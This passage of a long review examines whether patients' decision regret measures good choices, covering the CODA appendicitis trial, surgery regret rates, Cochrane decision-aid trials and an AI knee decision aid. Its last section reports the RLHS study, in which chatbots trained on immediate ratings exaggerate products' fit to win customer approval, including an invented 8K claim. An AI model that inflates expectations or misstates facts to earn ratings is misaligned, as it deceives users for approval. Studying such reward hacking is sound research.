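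Some of the apparent effect of regret on dropping out could simply come from the choice of test, which Wong and colleagues did not adjust for. People who chose the stool test had slightly more regret on average, and they also had more chances to drop out, because they had to return a sample every year while the others had one appointment to keep.

### The patient's mood

Anxious and depressed people tend to report more regret, but it is hard to tell which comes first. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* surveyed 227 relatives in Shanghai one, three and six months after a patient lost consciousness. It used a cross-lagged model, which predicts a relative's regret from her anxiety at the previous survey, allowing for the regret she already had, and also predicts anxiety from earlier regret.

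Between the first and third months, relatives with high regret went on to have more anxiety and depression, and anxious or depressed relatives were more likely to go on to have high regret. Between the third and sixth months, only the link from anxiety to later regret was statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that relatives had by then adapted to what had happened, so regret no longer added to their anxiety. The evidence for this change is thin. The coefficients were nearly equal, at 0.052 for anxiety predicting regret and 0.058 for regret predicting anxiety, but only the first was statistically significant. The model for anxiety also missed one of the researchers' own standards for fit and included no measure of the patients' condition. If a patient got worse, his daughter could become both more anxious and more regretful without either feeling causing the other.

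Mood cannot fully explain the regret scores. Average anxiety fell steadily, from 12.7 to 10.5 to 8.9 out of 21, while regret rose from 15.2 to 19.2 before falling to 13.6. The rise came in the early months, when the relatives were learning how little the patients were likely to recover.

Tews and colleagues' study also suggests that part of a regret score reflects the person more than any one decision. Sixty-nine of the patients had received surgery, radiotherapy and drug treatment, and rated their regret about each. The average score for each treatment was between 23 and 25. Patients who regretted one treatment also tended to regret the others, with correlations of 0.80 between radiotherapy and drugs, 0.62 between radiotherapy and surgery, and 0.52 between drugs and surgery.

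A gloomy patient might well give similar answers about all three treatments. The answers could also be similar because the treatments were often parts of one plan, and a patient who can no longer speak clearly may not know which of them to blame. The correlations were lower for surgery, which fits the second explanation because surgery is easier to remember as a separate event.

Patients' regret in the same study correlated with how they described their speech (0.40), teeth (0.39) and body image (0.37). It was not significantly associated with having severe long-term side effects of radiotherapy. Perhaps the formal grading of side effects misses what matters to patients, or perhaps unhappy patients rate both their symptoms and their decisions more negatively, which would inflate every correlation between two questionnaires.

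### The option not taken

Patients can only imagine the option they did not take, as *Decision regret in men living with and beyond nonmetastatic prostate cancer* notes, and nobody can check what they imagine. A man who is impotent after surgery compares his life with an imagined one after radiotherapy, and he may leave out the bowel problems that radiotherapy can cause.

Hirtsiefer and colleagues may have found an example of this. They asked men separately about the decision to have surgery and about the technique, which was either conventional open surgery or robot-assisted surgery. The two groups had similar regret about having surgery at all (9.5 after open surgery and 10.4 after robotic surgery), but regret about the technique was higher after open surgery (11.3 compared with 7.4).

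Yet the open and robotic surgery groups had almost the same scores for urinary symptoms and sexual function. The team had earlier found that patients did not know the two techniques control cancer equally well, and many people regard robotic surgery as more precise. A man who is impotent after open surgery can easily believe that robotic surgery would have prevented it, while a man who had robotic surgery is less likely to wish he had chosen the older method.

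But the men were not randomly assigned. Those who had open surgery were more likely to have high-risk cancer and signs of recurrence. When the researchers adjusted for recurrence and symptoms, the effect of technique was no longer distinguishable from chance.

Some alternatives are also easier to imagine than others. If antibiotics fail to cure a patient's appendicitis and she needs an operation after all, she can be fairly sure that having it on the first day would have saved her a week of illness. A patient who went straight to surgery never finds out whether antibiotics would have worked, so she has less reason for regret, even if her operation was unnecessary.

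### Regret about a treatment nobody chose

Randomized trials provide the best test of what regret scores measure, because the patients did not choose their treatment. The groups should also start out alike, on average, in temperament, values and state of mind. If one group then has more regret, the cause must be the treatment or something that followed from it.

*Perception of Treatment Success and Impact on Function with Antibiotics or Appendectomy* (Thompson, Voldal and colleagues, 2023) reports DRS scores from CODA's participants after 30 days. The trial had randomly assigned 1,552 people, and another 510 had declined random assignment and chosen their own treatment. About 10% of all participants had high regret, which the researchers defined as a score above 50 rather than the usual 25.

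In the randomised groups, the odds of high regret were 2.97 times as high with antibiotics as with surgery. If the overall rate in those groups was also about 10%, that would be roughly 15% of the antibiotics group and 5% of the surgery group. These patients were assigned their treatment at random, so none of the difference can come from one group having chosen better.

Regret scores favoured surgery, but other measures did not. Antibiotics did no worse than surgery on the trial's main outcome, general health at 30 days. Patients in the antibiotics group were also much less likely to miss more than ten days of work (odds ratio 0.39), so a hospital that ranked the two treatments by lost work instead of regret would prefer antibiotics.

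Patients who were given antibiotics but needed surgery anyway had the most regret, but those who avoided an operation still had more regret than the surgery group. Complications did not explain the difference either. Thompson and colleagues suggest that expectations may have differed, because people given antibiotics hope to avoid surgery, while people assigned to surgery know what is coming. Patients who still had their appendix may also have worried that the illness would return.

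Patients treated with antibiotics would have had reason to worry that the treatment would fail. *Randomized clinical trials comparing antibiotic therapy with appendicectomy for uncomplicated acute appendicitis* pooled several trials and reported a one-year success rate of 63% for antibiotics, compared with 92% for surgery. A survey at 30 days would reach some patients before their treatment failed, so regret about antibiotics could have grown later.

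The questionnaire's wording is another difficulty. Patients were asked to think about the decision to follow through with their initial treatment, although that treatment had been assigned at random. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have rated their decision to join the trial instead. A patient who had hoped for surgery and was given antibiotics could regret having left the treatment to chance.

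Overall regret was low in CODA, and most people in both groups accepted a treatment they had not picked. Both treatments may have been good enough that few people had cause to complain, or people may come to endorse whatever they receive. CODA can't show which explanation is right, because neither treatment was clearly bad. But the difference in regret between the groups does show that people didn't approve equally of whatever they received.

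If regret mainly measured how well a treatment suits a patient's values, the 510 people who chose their own treatment should have had less regret than those who were randomised. An exploratory analysis found no clear difference, although the confidence intervals were wide and the two sets of people differed in other ways. Those who chose antibiotics also tended to have more regret than those who chose surgery, as in the randomised groups.

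### From low regret to a good choice

A low rate of regret among a clinic's patients is good evidence that they are choosing well only if patients who choose badly usually regret their decisions.

Suppose that 80% of patients choose well, by some standard that a researcher could somehow check. Suppose also that 90% of the patients who chose well have low regret, and so do 85% of those who chose badly. The share of low-regret patients who chose well is then

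(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.81

Learning that a patient has low regret raises the chance that she chose well only from 80% to 81%, and 73% of patients with high regret also chose well. If only 40% of the patients who chose badly had low regret, learning that a patient had low regret would raise the chance that she chose well to 90%, and the score would be useful.

Nobody knows the real percentages, because there is no independent record of who chose badly. Evidence from CODA suggests that low regret is common even among people who made no choice, which makes the pessimistic calculation more plausible.

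Regret scores may still partly reflect the quality of the choice. Wallis and colleagues grouped prostate cancer patients by how dangerous the cancer was. Among men with low-risk disease, who had the least to gain from treatment, those who had surgery had 2.73 times the odds of regret of those under surveillance. Among men with high-risk disease, those who had radiotherapy had less regret than those under surveillance. This is the pattern one would expect if regret partly depended on whether the treatment suited the disease. The high-risk comparison is very uncertain, however, with an odds ratio of 0.12 after adjustment for symptoms and a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.92.

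Low regret is also good in itself, because a patient at peace with her decision is better off than one who keeps going over it, whether or not she chose well. A doctor can fairly tell new patients that few people regret a treatment, as long as nobody takes this to mean the treatment is the best one for them.

### Gender-affirming surgery

The most heated dispute over regret rates concerns gender-affirming surgery, which changes a person's body to fit their gender identity. Operations include removing or augmenting the breasts and constructing a vagina or penis. Supporters often cite very low rates of regret as evidence that the surgery is justified, while critics doubt that anyone has measured regret properly.

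The best-known figure for regret after gender-affirming surgery, about 1%, comes from a 2021 review of 27 studies covering 7,928 people, summarised by the science and health website Refractor. HealthDay's *Regret After Gender-Affirming Surgery Is Largely a Myth, Experts Say* (2024) reports a rate below 1% from another large review, whose researchers urged health workers to change how they think about these operations. Star Observer's *Study Suggests Gender Affirming Surgeries Have Lowest Regret Rates* describes a review of 55 studies that compared regret after this surgery with regret after other operations and major life decisions.

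Such comparisons are fair only if researchers measured regret the same way each time, because the rate depends heavily on which answers count as regret, as it did among the Chinese inpatients. The rates of 1% for gender-affirming surgery and 16% for prostate surgery may therefore exaggerate the difference in regret between the two.

*Guiding the conversation* surveyed surgeons about their patients' regret. Each surgeon picked a range for the number of patients they had operated on, and the researchers added up the low ends and the high ends separately. Surgeons are a convenient source for types of regret too rare to study in one clinic. But they can only report the regret they hear about, and a patient who bitterly regrets an operation may go to another doctor or to none.

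Studies in which patients themselves answer a standard questionnaire avoid this problem. *Long-Term Regret and Satisfaction With Decision Following Gender-Affirming Mastectomy* used the DRS with 139 people who had breast tissue removed between 1990 and 2020. Their median score was 0, compared with 5 among the Canadian family-practice patients. A median of 0 means only that at least half of them scored 0, although Refractor reports that all 139 did.

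The median follow-up was 3.6 years, and critics argue that regret may take longer to appear, for instance when someone's identity changes or they want to breastfeed a child. Many surveys also miss people who have lost touch with the clinic, and they may be the most unhappy.

To see how much missing responses could matter, suppose 1,000 people have surgery, 600 answer a survey and 6 of those report regret, for a published rate of 1%. If 5% of the other 400 also have regret, the true rate is 2.6%, more than twice the published one. For the true rate to reach 16%, though, 154 of the missing 400, or nearly 39%, would need to have regret. Published rates could therefore be several times too low, as critics say, but regret would probably still be uncommon, as defenders say.

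Small studies add to the uncertainty. *Prevalence of Regret in Gender-Affirming Surgery* (2024) combined 24 articles about 3,662 patients, most of them American, to find out how common regret was and what caused it. That averages about 150 patients per article. If 1% of people have regret, a study of 150 has about a 22% chance of finding nobody who does. At that rate, even the 7,928 people in the 2021 review would include only about 80 with regret, a small group for studying the reasons.

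The critics' strongest published support concerns detransition, which is related to regret but distinct from it. *Prevalence of detransition in persons seeking gender-affirming hormonal treatments* defined detransition strictly and included only empirical studies. It found that most of these looked back at past records or events and were too small to measure the rate reliably, and concluded that the subject needs long-term research. This doesn't show that regret after surgery is common. Hormones are a different treatment, and a person can stop transitioning because of hostility or ill health without regretting the transition, or regret surgery without detransitioning.

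People's reasons for regret vary too. The most common in the 2021 review was difficulty or dissatisfaction with life in the new gender role, and another was disappointment with their appearance. Refractor also describes people who lost a job because of the surgery, and others who came to see themselves as non-binary and were no longer satisfied with the result. Someone who lost a job may have made the right choice and be suffering from other people's reaction to it, while someone whose identity has changed is closer to saying that the surgery was wrong for them. Counting both simply as regret hides the distinction that matters most to patients considering the surgery.

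People may well also talk themselves into approving of anything they cannot undo. But removing a prostate is just as permanent, and a sizeable minority of men report regretting it, so rationalisation alone would not explain a regret rate near 1%. It might if people who had wanted an operation for years, and perhaps defended it to their families, had a much stronger motive to approve of it afterwards. Surveys of people who had the surgery can't test this. Researchers would need to follow similar people who wanted the operation but did not have it, and ask both groups the same questions for a decade or more.

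## What trials of decision aids show about regret as a test of good decisions

Trials of patient decision aids randomly assign some patients to get help with making a good decision. If the help works, and if regret depends on how good a decision was, those patients should have less regret later than the others.

### How the trials work

In a typical trial, researchers recruit patients who face a choice between reasonable options and give half of them, chosen at random, a decision aid. The aid sets out the options and their risks and helps patients work out what matters to them. For example, a man with prostate cancer might rate how important it is to him to stay continent. The other patients receive usual care, which may include a general leaflet.

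Researchers test knowledge and measure decisional conflict soon after the patient has used the aid or seen the doctor, and ask about regret months later. In the protocol for one American trial, *The comparative effectiveness of decision aids in diverse populations with early stage prostate cancer*, men answer ten questions about decisional conflict immediately after the consultation and complete the DRS at 12 months. The trial randomises groups of patients instead of individuals, which can prevent doctors from passing on what they have learned from the aid to patients assigned to go without it.

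*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined the results of such trials. It found 209 trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions. The table shows the main results, with scores out of 100.

| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials | People |
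|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +11.9 points | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 | 25,492 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | 7,796 |
| Feeling uninformed | −10.0 points | −12.3 to −7.7 | 58 | 12,104 |
| Unsure of own values | −7.9 points | −9.7 to −6.0 | 55 | 11,880 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | 4,348 |
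| Informed values-choice congruence | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | 9,377 |
| Decision regret | −1.23 points | −3.05 to 0.59 | 22 | 3,707 |

Decision aids clearly taught patients a lot and left them feeling better informed. They also seem to have improved the choices themselves. With an aid, 481 in every 1,000 people knew the relevant facts and chose the option that fit their values (informed values-choice congruence), compared with 295 under usual care.

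Decision aids lowered regret scores by only 1.23 points on average. That is equivalent to one patient in four changing one of their five answers by a single step, and even that could be due to chance. Stacey and colleagues concluded with high certainty that aids make no difference to regret.

Only about one trial in ten measured congruence, and a similar share measured regret. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a summary for the public, rates confidence in the congruence result as only moderate because of the small number of trials. Studies of cancer screening also rarely measure regret. Of the 21 studies in *Mixed-Method Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Shared Decision-Making Tools for Cancer Screening*, two measured it. One of those two found less regret with the tool, but the study had a high risk of bias.

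### How researchers decide that a choice fits

Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, hold that an aid works if it improves both the process of deciding and the quality of the choice. Congruence, the match between a choice and the patient's values, is an attempt to measure the quality of the choice without waiting to see how it turns out. Its appeal comes from the principle of autonomy. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* divides autonomy into the ability to make choices and the ability to live a life of one's own choosing, and a choice that conflicts with the patient's values does not satisfy the second.

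Researchers usually measure congruence in three steps:

1. They test whether the patient knows the key facts, and set a pass mark.
2. They ask how much she cares about each feature of the options.
3. They work out which option fits those answers and check whether she chose it.

Suppose the 67-year-old man with prostate cancer passes the test and rates avoiding incontinence 9 out of 10 and getting the cancer out of his body 4 out of 10. Monitoring fits his ratings better than surgery. If he has surgery, the researchers count his choice as incongruent.

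The third step is the hardest to defend. Some researchers set a rule in advance, such as comparing two ratings, but the rule may be arbitrary. Others fit a statistical model that predicts patients' choices from their ratings, and count a choice as congruent if it matches the prediction. The model is based on what patients chose, so if the surgeons at one hospital talk nearly everyone into surgery, the model will tend to predict surgery, and those choices will count as good.

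A fixed list of features can also leave out what the patient cares about most. The man in our example may have chosen surgery because his brother died under monitoring, and the questionnaire has no item for that. *Clarifying Values*, a meta-analysis of exercises that help patients state what matters to them, gives a similar warning about exercises that don't let users add their own features.

The same meta-analysis found that these exercises increased congruence, and that the most promising ones calculated how well each option matched the patient's ratings. It acknowledges that part of this advantage may come from the similarity between the exercise and the test. A patient who has just seen that her ratings point to option A can easily choose A, and the researchers will count her choice as congruent whether she discovered what she wants or just followed the computer.

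In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) tested an exercise that asks patients about trade-offs and adapts each question to their earlier answers. The exercise improved congruence, but patients did not report clearer values or less decisional conflict, so a trial that measured only how patients felt would have missed this improvement.

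A further problem comes from counting knowledge and fit together. Imagine that 70% of patients choose the option that fits their values, with or without an aid. If 42% of the usual-care group and 69% of the aid group pass the knowledge test, and passing is unrelated to fit, the congruent shares are

0.70 × 0.42 = 29% and 0.70 × 0.69 = 48%

These shares are almost the same as those in the Cochrane review, yet nobody in this example has chosen differently. People have only learned more from the aid about choices they would have made anyway. The real trials probably combine some of this effect with actual changes of mind.

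### How much regret a poor match could add

The Cochrane result looks like strong evidence that patients who choose against their values don't regret it. Some arithmetic shows why it isn't. Suppose that aids affect regret only by helping more people choose congruently. Then

fall in average regret = increase in the congruent share × extra regret from an incongruent choice

With decision aids, 186 more people per 1,000 made congruent choices. If an incongruent choice adds 10 points of regret, aids would lower average regret by only 1.9 points, because more than 800 of every 1,000 people would have the same congruence status with or without an aid. A fall of that size is well within the review's interval.

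Dividing each of the review's figures by 0.186 shows how much extra regret is compatible with the trials.

| Change in average regret | Extra regret from an incongruent choice |
|---|---|
| −3.05 (largest fall in the interval) | 16.4 points |
| −1.23 (best estimate) | 6.6 points |
| +0.59 (largest rise in the interval) | −3.2 points |

An incongruent choice could therefore add about 16 points to the regret score, add nothing, or even reduce it a little. A 16-point increase would be a large effect, slightly more than the standard deviation of scores among the Canadian family-practice patients (15.1). Because the trials leave all of these possibilities open, the null result does not show that regret is unrelated to the quality of a decision.

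The 16-point ceiling is a rough estimate. Multiplying 295 by the pooled ratio of 1.75 gives 516 people per 1,000 instead of 481, probably because the pooled ratio weights the trials differently from a simple count. With 516, the ceiling falls to about 14 points. If only half of the 186 people chose differently, and the rest only passed the knowledge test, the ceiling rises to about 33 points.

A more serious problem is that the figures for congruence and regret come from different sets of trials. If the aids in the regret trials increased congruence by only 100 people per 1,000, an incongruent choice could add at most about 30 points of regret, compared with about 10 points if the aids increased congruence by 300 people per 1,000.

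*Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids for Postmastectomy Breast Reconstruction* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) combined seven trials with 579 women who were deciding whether and how to have a breast rebuilt after cancer surgery. The aids had no detectable effect on regret (−1.55 points, with an interval from −6.00 to 2.90). But they had no detectable effect on informed choice either, so there was little reason to expect them to lower regret through better choices.

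The calculation also assumes that aids affect regret only by improving choices, which is doubtful. A woman who has studied a table of every option's advantages knows what she gave up, which may increase her regret. If this added one point to everyone's regret while better choices removed three, the average would fall by only two. An aid could also lower regret without improving the choice, by making patients feel they had been careful.

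### Other explanations for the null result

The limited room for improvement at low scores can't be the whole explanation. Becerra-Perez and colleagues found an average score of 16.5 across studies, which could fall by much more than three points.

Many of the trials were too small to detect small differences in regret. The 22 that measured regret had an average of 168 participants. If regret scores have a standard deviation of 20, a trial with 84 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 9 points. Detecting a difference of 1.9 points with the same probability would take about 3,500 people in a single trial, nearly as many as all 22 had together.

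The questionnaire's random error is a weaker explanation, because it averages out in large groups. The scale might still be insensitive if its statements miss what a better decision changes, in which case a different questionnaire might detect the benefit. *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients With Cancer* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 trials with 4,303 patients. Aids increased knowledge by 0.91 standard deviations and reduced decisional conflict by 0.23, but satisfaction with the decision rose by only 0.03. The interval for satisfaction ran from −0.42 to 0.48, so asking about satisfaction instead of regret did not show a clear benefit, though a worthwhile improvement is still possible.

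The small fall in conflict may help to explain the small fall in regret. Becerra-Perez and colleagues found that patients with more decisional conflict tend to have more regret later, so aids that reduce conflict might also reduce regret. In the breast reconstruction trials, conflict fell by 5.4 points. In the 2003 validation, the two scales correlated at between 0.31 and 0.52. If scores on both scales are equally spread out, and the whole correlation comes from conflict causing regret, a 5.4-point fall in conflict would lower regret by 1.7 to 2.8 points. The trials' estimate of a 1.55-point fall in regret is close to that range, but the interval is so wide that conflict may equally have no effect on regret.

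Short follow-up is another possibility. In the breast reconstruction trials that used the DRS, the last survey came about seven weeks after the start in one, six months in another and a year in a third. Seven weeks is too early for many women to know how they feel about a reconstruction, and some might not have had it yet.

*Empowering patients in decision‐making in radiation oncology* (Leech, Katz and colleagues, 2020) describes a Dutch trial by Cuypers and colleagues in men with low- or intermediate-risk prostate cancer and at least two suitable treatments. One group received usual care. The other also used a web-based aid that explained all the treatments, took them through exercises about their values and produced a summary to bring to the next consultation. The analysis covered 336 men, 235 of them in the aid group. Even twelve months after treatment, the groups had similar regret and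 were equally satisfied with the information they had received. Men's anxiety and depression when they made the decision seemed to affect their later regret.

This was close to an ideal setting for a decision aid, because the choice was preference-sensitive and the follow-up was long enough for most side effects to appear. The result therefore makes a large effect on regret less likely. But side effects also influence regret, and the differences they cause would make a modest effect of the aid hard to detect.

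The remaining explanation is that regret has little to do with whether people chose well. This is entirely possible, since the appendicitis trial showed that most people accept even a treatment assigned at random. To test it, researchers would need to measure both congruence and regret in the same patients, in trials large enough to detect a two-point difference. Comparing patients who chose congruently with those who didn't would also help, but the two groups might differ in education, mood or the quality of their care.

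### An AI decision aid for knee replacement

In one recent trial, patients who used a decision aid had less regret. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) studied 201 patients with advanced knee arthritis at a clinic in Austin, Texas. The patients were deciding whether to have the joint replaced, an operation that leaves about one person in five without worthwhile improvement.

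Both groups received educational material about the condition and its treatments. One group also answered questions about the pain relief they wanted, the recovery time they could manage and the surgical risk they would accept. Each patient in that group then received a report with a personal prediction of how they would do after surgery. The predictions came from software trained on the records of more than 700,000 people who had had knee replacements. The researchers called the simulation of each patient a digital twin.

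The predictions were moderately accurate. In 77% of pairs made up of one patient who benefited and one who did not, the model gave the first patient the higher chance of benefit. For complications, the figure was 72%. The model predicted only the results of surgery, so patients could not compare them with personal forecasts for physiotherapy or weight loss.

| | Full AI aid | Education only |
|---|---|---|
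| Quality of the decision process, out of 100 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Received the treatment they wanted | 91% | 76% |
| Had a knee replacement | 25% | 15% |
| Regret at 3 months | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| Regret at 6–9 months | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Knee health at 3 months, out of 100 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Knee health at 6–9 months, out of 100 | 69.5 | 47.0 |

The difference in regret at three months could be due to chance. By six to nine months it had grown to 9.0 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 15.4, and it remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. A trial that stopped at three months would have reported no effect, which supports the idea that some earlier trials measured regret too soon.

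At three months, the two groups had similar knee outcomes and similar regret. At six to nine months, the group with the AI aid had less regret, but it also had much better knee outcomes. The obvious explanation is that patients whose knees had improved were happier with their decisions.

The arithmetic from the Cochrane review supports this. With the aid, fifteen more patients in every 100 received the treatment they wanted. If the aid lowered regret only by preventing these mismatches, each mismatch would have to add about 60 points of regret (9.0 divided by 0.151). That is far more than the same kind of calculation allows for the Cochrane trials, so most of the difference in regret must have had another cause.

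The improvement in the knees is hard to explain. Ten more people in every 100 had surgery in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if surgery improved a knee by 40 points more than other care, ten extra operations per 100 people would raise the group's average by only four points, and the actual gap between the groups was more than 22. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged, gave them more realistic expectations and helped them stick to their treatment.

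Another possibility is that the patients' answers were biased. Patients and clinicians knew who had received the full tool, and the patients rated their own knees. A patient given a personalised prediction by an impressive new system may rate her knee, her decision and her consultation more generously.

The trial also can't show whether the AI was responsible for any benefit, because the full tool added both the questions about preferences and the predictions. A paper questionnaire about preferences might have worked just as well. Comparing the full tool with the same tool without its predictions would show whether the predictions helped.

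Similar trials give little reason to expect the same result again. Jayakumar and colleagues describe earlier work by Bansback and colleagues, who combined an online aid with a report for the surgeon on each patient's likely outcomes. The combination improved decision quality in their first trial, mostly by increasing knowledge. Their later trial found no clear advantage over usual care in regret, satisfaction or quality of life. They thought patients and surgeons in a busy clinic may have had too little time to use the tools properly.

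Most other research on AI decision aids concerns what people think of them. *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids to inform shared decision making* covered 26 studies. Patients found the tools easy to use, while clinicians worried about outdated information and about giving patients too much or too little treatment. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* concludes that the evidence so far justifies only cautious interest. It cites a review of 39 publications whose methods differed too much to combine their results into one estimate of the effect.

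### Whether trials should measure regret at all

Some researchers think a decision aid should be judged by what happens before the outcome is known. *Making a decision about trial participation* explains that asking people later can be misleading, because those who join a clinical trial may view that decision more favorably if they then receive the treatment they hoped for.

Elwyn and Miron-Shatz proposed a way to avoid this problem in 2010. They separated deliberation, in which a patient gathers information, imagines how each option might feel and forms preferences, from choosing an option. Researchers can assess deliberation before treatment starts. According to *Reconciling the theory and reality of shared decision‐making*, Elwyn and Miron-Shatz consider a decision good if the patient recognises that she has a choice between options whose outcomes matter to her, and forms a view of how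 desirable those outcomes are.

The same paper objects that a patient could meet this standard while being badly mistaken. A man might understand that he can choose surgery or monitoring, and have firm views about both, but believe that monitoring means nobody will check on his cancer again. Elwyn and Miron-Shatz deliberately left out how patients use information to reach their views. The paper proposes examining patients' reasoning, including their mental shortcuts. This would reveal the man's error, but it would take far longer than a five-item questionnaire, and somebody would have to judge which reasoning was good enough.

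Decisional conflict is the usual measure taken before the outcome, but it has critics too. In *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007) accepted that aids should help patients make informed choices that fit their preferences, but questioned the common practice of judging aids by whether they clarify patients' values or reduce conflict. They doubted that existing aids could, or should, be used to clarify values, and wanted more research before values clarification exercises became routine.

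Reducing conflict is a doubtful goal because some decisions are close. If a man learns from a decision aid that surgery and radiotherapy would suit him about equally well, he may become less sure what to do. His higher score on the Decisional Conflict Scale would count against the aid, even though his uncertainty is a reasonable response to the facts. He may also think longer and more carefully because he feels torn.

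A similar objection applies to regret. If an aid praised surgery and left out the figures for incontinence, men who used it might feel very sure of their choice and, if all went well, have no regret. An honest aid would leave some of them aware of what they had given up. Researchers who ranked the two aids by decisional conflict and regret could easily prefer the dishonest one.

These are good reasons not to use low regret as proof that an aid improved decisions, but weaker reasons for leaving regret out of trials. A patient's autonomy depends on whether she understood her options and chose freely, and she can do both and still regret her choice later. But doctors also have a duty to avoid causing needless suffering, including regret.

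Decision aids could plausibly cause regret because they give patients more responsibility. Stacey and colleagues found that 28% fewer people left the decision to their clinician. Someone who would have been content to follow her surgeon's advice may blame herself when her own choice goes wrong. Cochrane therefore treats regret as a possible unwanted effect of decision aids, not as a measure of their success.

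The trials are much more informative about harm than about decision quality. The upper end of the interval for regret was a rise of 0.59 points, so decision aids almost certainly don't cause a large increase in average regret. This finding is useful to a hospital considering the aids, and it doesn't depend on assuming that regretful patients chose badly.

An average can still hide harm to a few people. If an aid raised regret by 30 points in one patient in 50 and left everyone else unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.6 points. Trials would be more likely to detect this if they also reported how many patients in each group had very high scores.

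## AI experiments that use judgments made after the outcome

Patients' regret takes months or years to measure because the consequences of treatment take that long to appear. AI developers can shorten this delay by simulating the consequences of an AI assistant's advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which a rater sees a plausible outcome of the advice before judging the assistant.

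### How hindsight simulation works

The main experiments take place in an imaginary online shop. A customer chooses between three products, such as televisions, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. In some versions she also wants the lowest price. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer can learn about the features only by asking. The training data come from many repetitions of four steps:

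1. The customer, played by a language model, asks the chatbot about the products.
2. She buys one of them or leaves with nothing.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next, produces the outcome. She learns whether her purchase meets the requirement.
4. She compares this visit with a visit to another shop's chatbot and picks the service she preferred.

The researchers imitated ordinary RLHF by leaving out the third step, so the customer judged the service before learning how her purchase turned out. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them to train two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

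The researchers also needed a measure of success that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, which they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement scores −1. Otherwise, her score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

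### Why immediate ratings reward inflated expectations

At the end of the chat, the customer doesn't yet know whether the television will suit her. Her rating depends on her expectations, which come mostly from the chatbot. Training can therefore raise immediate ratings either by improving what customers buy or by making them more optimistic about it.

Suppose a television has a 30% chance of meeting her requirement, and that she values a suitable set at +1 and an unsuitable one at −1. Then

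expected value = chance of success × (+1) + chance of failure × (−1)

If the chatbot gives her the true odds, she expects −0.40 from buying the television, so she doesn't buy it and scores 0. If it convinces her that the chance is 95%, she expects 0.90 and buys it. The exaggeration therefore gets the higher immediate rating, 0.90 against 0. Customers who buy will actually average −0.40, so the honest answer gets the higher rating in hindsight.

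Liang and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone optimises for it. Their remedy can use outcomes simulated by the world model instead of real ones. If the world model doesn't see the conversation, exaggeration by the chatbot cannot change its predictions and so gives the chatbot no advantage, even if those predictions are wrong.

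A bad world model could still do harm. If it wrongly predicted that cheap televisions usually have 8K resolution, training would favour recommending them. The argument also depends on the customer's preferences staying fixed. A chatbot could get good hindsight ratings by persuading her that resolution hardly matters, so that an inferior set no longer disappoints her. This would be a response shift caused by the chatbot, and showing her the outcome would not prevent it.

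The simulation must also run for long enough. Suppose consequences count for less the later they occur, by a factor γ for each period of delay. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping after N periods. As a share of the largest possible difference between two assistants, it is

maximum share left out = γ^(N+1)

If γ is 0.9 per month, stopping after six months leaves out up to 48% of that difference, and stopping after two years leaves out up to 7%. Buyers can see a television's resolution on the first day, but some of the damage from radiotherapy takes years to appear. The proof that hindsight feedback approaches the ideal also assumes that raters judge what happened with random error but no bias. The medical evidence on mood and memory makes it doubtful that real people are unbiased in this way.

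### What happened in the simulations

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B under two training methods, one that builds a separate preference model and one that learns directly from the comparisons. Satisfaction and true utility both range from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Preference model, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
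| Direct, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings produced almost perfect satisfaction, but customers' purchases scored an average of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. One chatbot trained this way recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its table did not list that television's resolution.

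Hindsight training made the average positive, but 0.18 is still far below 1. The researchers found the same pattern in simulations of restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. They also replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. With the preference-model method, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, which supports their claim that the predictions need not be very accurate. However, a shop whose products have eight listed features is much easier to simulate than someone's marriage or career.

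A user judging in hindsight can still miss a chatbot's error. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the hindsight-trained chatbot told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it, and it met her requirement. She never learned that the cheaper one also had adjustable racks, so she had no reason to complain about paying $180 too much.

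Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, because the customer learns only about the product she bought. They also tested a version in which she learned about all the products, and this brought satisfaction and true utility closer together. Patients get only partial hindsight, so they have to imagine how the option they did not take would have turned out.

### The study with real people

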